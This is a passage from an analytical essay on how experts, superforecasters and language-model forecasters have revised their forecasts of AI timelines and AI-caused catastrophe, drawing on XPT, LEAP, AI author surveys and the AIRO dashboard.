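Discounting a clever argument can also be sensible. Articulate people can make a good case for many predictions that turn out false. Suppose they could do so for 90% of true warnings and 60% of false ones. Hearing a good case would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and should raise a 0.1% forecast to 0.15%. One sceptic compared the concerned side's scenarios to fears that the Y2K date-handling fault would cripple computers on 1 January 2000. The sceptics had also spent months on the subject in 2022, so an argument they had considered then was not new evidence.

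Discounting arguments that lack a demonstration is risky, because nobody can update a forecast after human extinction. A forecaster who waits for a demonstration is assuming that a smaller, survivable disaster will come first.

Group loyalty would produce similar numbers. Each side expected the most informative development before 2030 to be a change of mind among people like themselves. The median sceptic would ignore a change of mind among alignment researchers. Forecasting Research Institute researchers thought this was more likely to reflect trust than conformity, because people whose reasoning you respect have probably learned something important if they change their minds. But someone who accepts evidence only after their own side has accepted it will be slow to learn anything that side dislikes. One XPT participant suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

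Karger and colleagues favour a related explanation, that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely where they did not risk an embarrassing result. The people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. That overestimate suggests a lack of contact with other views. The extreme long-range forecasts are weaker evidence, because anyone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it surpasses people would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

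How the organisers recruited participants must have contributed too. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. For the 2023 project, the organisers deliberately chose people whose forecasts were far apart. The sceptics had already heard four months of argument and still gave forecasts below 1%, so the project selected them partly for being hard to persuade. Its results are weak evidence of how someone with a forecast of 3% and no settled opinion would respond to the same 80 hours.

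### Whose short-range forecasts were better

If one side had clearly better judgement, its refusal to move would be easier to defend. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more:

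| AI result | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

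AI reached the Olympiad standard in July 2025. In 2022 the median expert had expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035.

Each result was two to four times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they are far from independent, because the same general advance in language models contributed to all of them. The true ratio is probably much closer to the ratio for a single result.

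The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the experts forecast 60 times the true amount and the superforecasters 32 times. Experts may simply expect faster change in the technologies they study, which would explain both results.

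The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual in each group did not beat either of two simple forecasts, that nothing would change or that recent trends would continue. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

Participants' accuracy on these short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of risk by 2100, so it gave neither side a reason to defer to the other. This doesn't show that the two sides' long-range forecasts are equally good. Many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, and someone can do well on those by expecting little to change. The two sides disagree about whether AI will break that pattern.

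### Two kinds of resistance

The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% over eight weeks of argument, which implies a likelihood ratio of 1.2. That update was about right if the concerned side's case was mostly eloquence, but much too small if the case was sound. Even a likelihood ratio of 5 would have raised the forecast only to 0.5%. We can't tell from this update alone whether the sceptics saw through rhetoric or ignored good evidence.

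The concerned group's forecasts are ambiguous in the same way. After listening to the sceptics, six of its 11 members lowered their forecasts and five left them unchanged. Those five may have already taken into account the objection that "killing everyone is hard", or they may have been unwilling to reconsider.

The checks used for nuclear threats don't help much with arguments about AI risk. An argument doesn't become public on a particular date, no later event shows whether it was empty rhetoric, and the people best qualified to judge its strength are the ones who disagree. Researchers could learn more from questions that resolve within a year. They could randomly give some forecasters a sound argument and others an equally persuasive one with a hidden flaw. Forecasters who resist rhetoric well would respond only to the sound argument, and stubborn ones would respond to neither.

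The cruxes provide another test, since most of those questions resolve by 2030 and participants have recorded how much each answer should change their forecasts. But a sceptic could still dispute what an answer implies. One, with the alias James, warned that AI might pass the METR test in a weak sense, "Yes, but only barely", and that passing might prompt people to build better safeguards. Tetlock's Soviet specialists made similar excuses after their forecasts had failed. James at least gave these reasons beforehand, when others could still ask what would count as a convincing pass.

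## AI-risk forecasts after capability results and public warnings

Between 2022 and 2026, AI companies released far more capable models, and some of the people who had helped build them warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Forecasters who had barely changed their forecasts after months of argument now had new evidence and rhetoric to respond to. Many of them began to expect powerful AI sooner. Changes in their forecasts of catastrophe are harder to track, because researchers have rarely asked the same survey question twice.

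A forecaster can change the date without changing the danger. Suppose someone thinks that AI, once it surpasses people, has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe soon afterwards. New results persuade this person that such AI will come earlier:

| Deadline | Chance of such AI, before and after | Forecast of catastrophe, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 40%, 55% | 2%, 2.75% |
| 2100 | 80%, 85% | 4%, 4.25% |
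| None | 95%, 95% | 4.75%, 4.75% |

If capability results suggest that advanced AI will arrive earlier, a forecast of catastrophe with no deadline should rise only if earlier arrival also makes catastrophe more likely, for instance by leaving less time to make AI safe. Good news about safety could also offset the effect of an earlier date. So a steady risk forecast during fast progress doesn't necessarily mean the forecaster ignored the progress.

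### Surveys of AI authors

The longest series comes from the surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. In the six years from 2016 to 2022, the year by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved only from 2061 to 2060. It then moved 13 years in a little over one. Grace and colleagues also asked about the danger in both later rounds:

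| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance that machines outperform people at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of the same | 2029 | 2027 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |
| AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, median | 5% | 5% |
| People's inability to control AI causes the same, median | 10% | 10% |
| Long-run effect of such machines is "extremely bad", average | 14% | 9% |

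Forecast dates for nearer-term milestones moved less than the headline dates. Of the 32 specific tasks in both surveys, respondents expected 21 sooner than before and 11 later, and the average date moved by one year.

The two questions about extinction had no deadline, so earlier dates alone gave respondents no reason to raise their answers. The medians can also miss small changes, because people tend to answer in round numbers and 5% is a popular one. Averages are more sensitive to small changes, but only 149 people answered the first extinction question in 2022. Their average was 15.7%, compared with 16.2% a year later. With so few answers, the true change could plausibly have been anywhere from a fall of three percentage points to a rise of four.

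The fall from 14% to 9% in the last row is based on larger samples. It may not reflect optimism, because respondents also gave slightly lower probabilities to extremely good outcomes. The two rounds also had different respondents.

The wording of the question affected forecasts more than the year of the survey did. The median probability was 10% for extinction caused by losing control of AI, but only 5% for extinction caused by AI in general. This is inconsistent, because the general question includes loss of control. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of the two questions, and the same gap appeared in both years. Like the analysts in Istanbul who read about an invasion of Poland, respondents may have found a disaster more believable when the question included a cause.

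AI Impacts, the research group behind the surveys, lists a further 2024 round in its *FAQ*. Todd (2026) reports one result from that round in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The 2023 respondents had expected this in 27 years, or about 2050. The big shift of 2023 therefore did not continue, at least on this question. Both dates now look far too late, since Todd also reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

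Researchers may have become more worried since then. In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In 2023, about 35% of the AI authors surveyed said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. But the two surveys had different respondents and questions, and people can come to favour a slowdown without changing their risk forecast. For example, someone who has always put the chance of extinction at 5% may want to slow down once the danger seems close.

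### A panel that answered twice

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's recurring survey, can measure changes of mind more directly because many of its panellists stay on from one wave to the next. In the summer of 2025 it asked them how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the answers to the same question from April and May 2026:

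| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The matched panel had 264 experts and superforecasters. About 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. That is roughly 40 large rises against 29 large falls, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in five. Most of the evidence for a real shift is therefore in the averages and in the level each person thought most likely. The superforecasters' most common choice was level 7 in 2025 and level 8 in 2026.

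Superforecasters moved nearly twice as far as experts, which cut the gap between the groups from 0.36 points to 0.17. Nine months of AI progress narrowed the gap more than eight weeks of argument had in 2023, although the people and the question were different. Some superforecasters may also have moved towards the experts because they had read the panel's published results.

The public's forecasts changed little, which is weak evidence that headlines were not the main cause. Superforecasters and experts follow technical results more closely than most people do, and their forecasts changed more. But this comparison works only if the public saw the headlines, and most people may not have been thinking much about AI. At the end of 2025, about 0.6% of Americans named computers or technology as the country's most important problem. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed forecasts for 2025 from 421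 people recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI, and their median forecast for this figure was 2%.

The nine-month change was probably too small, judging by results that exceeded the panel's forecasts. Todd, who is also a LEAP panellist, forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected a lower score. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July.

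By the 2026 survey the panel had raised its forecasts, but AI still progressed faster than the panel expected. When the survey opened on 20 April, AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours, with an 80% success rate. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

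The averaging rule implies that a forecaster who is surprised in the same direction every few months should revise the forecast now, though a single acceleration in AI progress could explain all of these misses. Todd says many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one because nobody could tell in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up would last. This hedge was reasonable, but it was bound to look wrong whichever trend held. He also admits that he mistakenly treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as tiny, when on the relevant curve it was as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

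### The same panel on catastrophe

A higher level on Silver's scale doesn't mean more danger. Agriculture is at level 9, and in the same survey 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years. In its next wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, LEAP asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' forecasts assuming slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their overall forecasts.

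| Experts' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe by 2050 five times as likely as slow progress would, and a catastrophe by 2030 more than 12 times as likely.

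These answers also suggest how far a capability result should move the overall forecast. Leaving aside LEAP's intermediate scenario, which would change the calculation somewhat, the 2050 figures fit an expert who gave rapid progress a 25% chance, because 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% is 2%. The 2030 figures imply nearly the same chance, so the answers are fairly consistent. If a run of startling results raised this expert's probability of rapid progress to 50%, the 2050 forecast should rise from 2% to 3%. Even forecasters who follow the evidence closely should therefore change their risk forecast by much less than the capability news might suggest.

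The overall forecasts are also odd because they imply a nearly constant risk of 0.07% or 0.08% a year, whether the deadline is 2030, 2050 or 2100. In the previous wave, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in about 2050. LEAP's question describes this as AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all desk work. If the danger comes mainly from AI at that level, the yearly risk should be much lower now than in the middle of the century. The medians may come from different people, or many experts may have been thinking of nearer dangers, such as weapons.

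In 2022, the XPT's AI experts gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe of this size by 2100, and its superforecasters gave 2.13%. We can't infer from the LEAP experts' 5% that AI experts have become less worried, because the two panels are different. More than 40% of the XPT's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, whereas LEAP aimed to recruit leading computer scientists, industry figures, policy researchers and economists.

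LEAP has yet to publish a second set of answers to compare with these, so there is no matched before-and-after comparison for catastrophic risk as there is for AI's impact. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the next wave, in June and July 2026, which was about benefits such as longer lives. When the institute wrote about catastrophic risk again in September, it still used the May and June figures.

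### Why another survey put the risk above 10%

In June 2026, the month LEAP finished collecting those forecasts, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published much higher estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these risks, the experts gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. They gave 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design. LEAP's experts had given 0.3% for roughly the same period.

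Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues defined it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy. LEAP set its threshold at the deaths of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62%, 31 times their forecast for the larger catastrophe.

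The published figures are also means, and in the 2023 survey of AI authors the mean estimate for extinction was about three times the median. Saeri and colleagues caution that their numbers summarise what experts believe and aren't calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% threshold.

A calculation supports that caution. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the right figure is lower, but few of the experts would probably have given anything close to that if asked directly.

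The experts gave their answers in late 2025, several months before publication, so they could not have been responding to the AI news of spring 2026. A newspaper reader who saw the figures that June might have assumed they were. The survey was a Delphi study, in which participants see each other's ratings and reasons and can revise their own over several rounds. Any revisions between rounds were responses to other experts, so they can't show how the group would have reacted to a new model or a speech.

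### Forecasters who changed direction

Forecasters who repeatedly publish dates leave a more detailed record than most surveys do. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025. Over the rest of that year, both moved their dates for human-level AI later, as did the forecaster Peter Wildeford, the Metaculus community and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Todd, unusually, moved his date earlier. Of the well-known forecasters who had published at least two dates, all who revised theirs between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

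Forecasters might move their dates later and then earlier again because they follow fashion, or because progress first looked slower than they had thought and then sped up. The reasons Kokotajlo and Lifland gave favour the second explanation. After publishing their scenario, they lowered their estimate of how much AI had been speeding up software research at the scenario's start, which fits their later dates. By mid-2026 they were using three measures: the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete, how much it sped up programmers, and the revenue of the leading company. Kokotajlo was struck that all three pointed to about the same date. Events had also followed the scenario at 70% to 90% of its pace, which both men could check against their written predictions.

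One of their inputs was a set of surveys of Anthropic's staff, who have an interest in the answer. The staff reported that AI made them 1.25 times as fast at coding, and seven months later 4 times as fast. Kokotajlo thought they were probably exaggerating. He guessed how much to discount their reports, using a speed-up of 2 for the present and assuming that it would grow much more slowly than the surveys implied.

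Stated reasons may leave out the influence of colleagues, and these forecasters read each other's work and were reacting to the same few models. People are more likely to publish a new date when they have changed their minds, which makes the swings look larger and more unanimous than they were. The records give only dates, so they don't show whether the same people raised their forecasts of catastrophe in 2026 or had lowered them in 2025.

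Forecasting AI timelines and benchmark scores well would not show that someone is right about the danger. Three-quarters of Epoch AI's 421 forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad results, such as extinction. As a group, they forecast 2025 quite well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too low on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual), too high on a coding test (88% forecast, 81% actual), and expected about half the revenue that three leading AI companies earned. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

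### Open letters and company heads

In May 2023, many AI scientists and company heads signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which called for the world to give extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. No before-and-after data isolate the statement's effect on experts' forecasts.

The surveys of AI authors come closest to a before-and-after test of the statement, since one round preceded it and the next followed it by a few months. But the launch of ChatGPT, the release of GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause all fell between the same two rounds. The median forecasts of extinction didn't change. If the statement raised them, something else must have lowered them by about as much. The small sample of 2022 could also hide a modest effect on the average. In the clearest individual response on record, a participant in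 the 2023 debates halved a forecast of 60%, partly because so many leading figures had signed the statement.

The effect of company heads' risk figures on expert forecasts is no easier to study. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance of disaster at 25%, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes as his estimate for extinction within the next few decades. Eight months later the median LEAP expert gave 2% for a much less extreme catastrophe by 2050. The experts clearly hadn't adopted his number, but they might have said 1% if he had never spoken, and nobody had asked them before he gave his figure.

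Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of the same panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings that superintelligence was imminent. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd's later scoring suggests that the panel was too skeptical. He found that the company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, and that someone who heard "six months" and assumed six to 18 months would have done well. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics, in a forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus had called "pure fantasy".

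On capabilities, at least, people who dismissed AI company leaders' statements as salesmanship made less accurate forecasts. That is only a slight reason to take the leaders' risk figures more seriously, because a company head can see how quickly the next model is improving, but nobody has inside knowledge of how often powerful AI leads to extinction.

Some forecasters responded instead to a costly decision by an AI company. In LEAP's May and June survey, those who expected a government to soon restrict an AI release pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous level. Others argued the opposite, that governments would have less need to act if companies restrained themselves.

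Another wave of warnings came in September 2026. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, who now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A week later, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) linked a new poll to these warnings. About two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Without an earlier poll that used the same question, this concern can't be attributed to the warnings. The apparent solution to a Millennium Prize problem also came out that month, so the effects of the warnings and the evidence would have been hard to separate even with a matched panel.

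Comparing an alarmed audience with a calmer one also can't show whether speakers raised its estimates, because the audience may have been alarmed beforehand. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience gave an average probability of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a similar question. Someone who surveyed the audience only after the event might have attributed this tenfold difference to the speakers.

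### Forecasts by language models

Since September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute has also published catastrophe forecasts from language models, on a dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). AIRO uses the median forecast of four leading models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Its question is almost the same as LEAP's, with a threshold of at least 10% of humanity.

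| AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO, 10 September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The models' forecasts imply that the yearly risk is highest between 2030 and 2050, at nearly 0.3%, and about half that afterwards. That pattern fits the idea of a dangerous transition to powerful AI better than the experts' nearly constant rate does.

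AIRO also measures how the risk forecast depends on capabilities. Each model first predicts the best score that any AI will have in six months on an index that combines many benchmarks. It then assumes that the score will be at the 75th percentile of its prediction, a level it gives a 25% chance of being exceeded. This assumption raises the forecast of catastrophe by 2030 from 0.47% to about 0.67%, a factor of 1.42, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.4.

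That factor may be the least reliable number on the dashboard. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Specialists he spoke to thought the AI forecasters had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. A conditional forecast also doesn't isolate a cause. If progress is unexpectedly fast, competition between companies may also be fiercer, and the extra risk could come from the competition.

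AI models are about as good as skilled people at forecasting ordinary short-range questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. The institute's own benchmark had shown one model level with superforecasters in July, but Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that this benchmark compares new models with forecasts that people made in 2024. None of these tests covers catastrophes, and AI forecasters share at least one weakness with people. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 the best people and the best AI systems both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

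Language models have no careers to protect and can answer the same question every week, but news coverage may still affect their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model chooses its own web searches and sources before it gives a probability. A week of frightening headlines will therefore change what the models find, even if the danger is the same. The models also learned from human writing, including decades of arguments about dangerous machines, and may have absorbed some of the writers' habits of judgement.

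The first published forecasts can't show whether AIRO overreacts. The models made them on 10 September, the day Chivers's article appeared, so there is no published forecast from before that month's warnings to compare them with. The models at least don't simply repeat their makers' estimates. Anthropic's Opus 5 gave the lowest forecast for 2050, 1.5%, although the company's head had said 25%.

The dashboard's median can also change when its membership does, even if no model revises its forecast. The dashboard uses the four current highest-scoring models, so a new release can displace one of them. The forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%. If the middle two were both 6%, and a new model forecasting 1.5%, like Opus 5, replaced the one with the highest forecast, the median would fall to 3.75%. To measure whether models update their forecasts, a researcher would have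 to follow each model separately, as a matched panel follows the same people.

Language models allow an experiment that would be very hard to run on people. A researcher could give the same model the same file of evidence many times, adding a company head's warning to half the copies and a new test result to the other half. Earlier runs wouldn't affect later ones, so any consistent difference between the two sets of forecasts would be due to what the researcher added.
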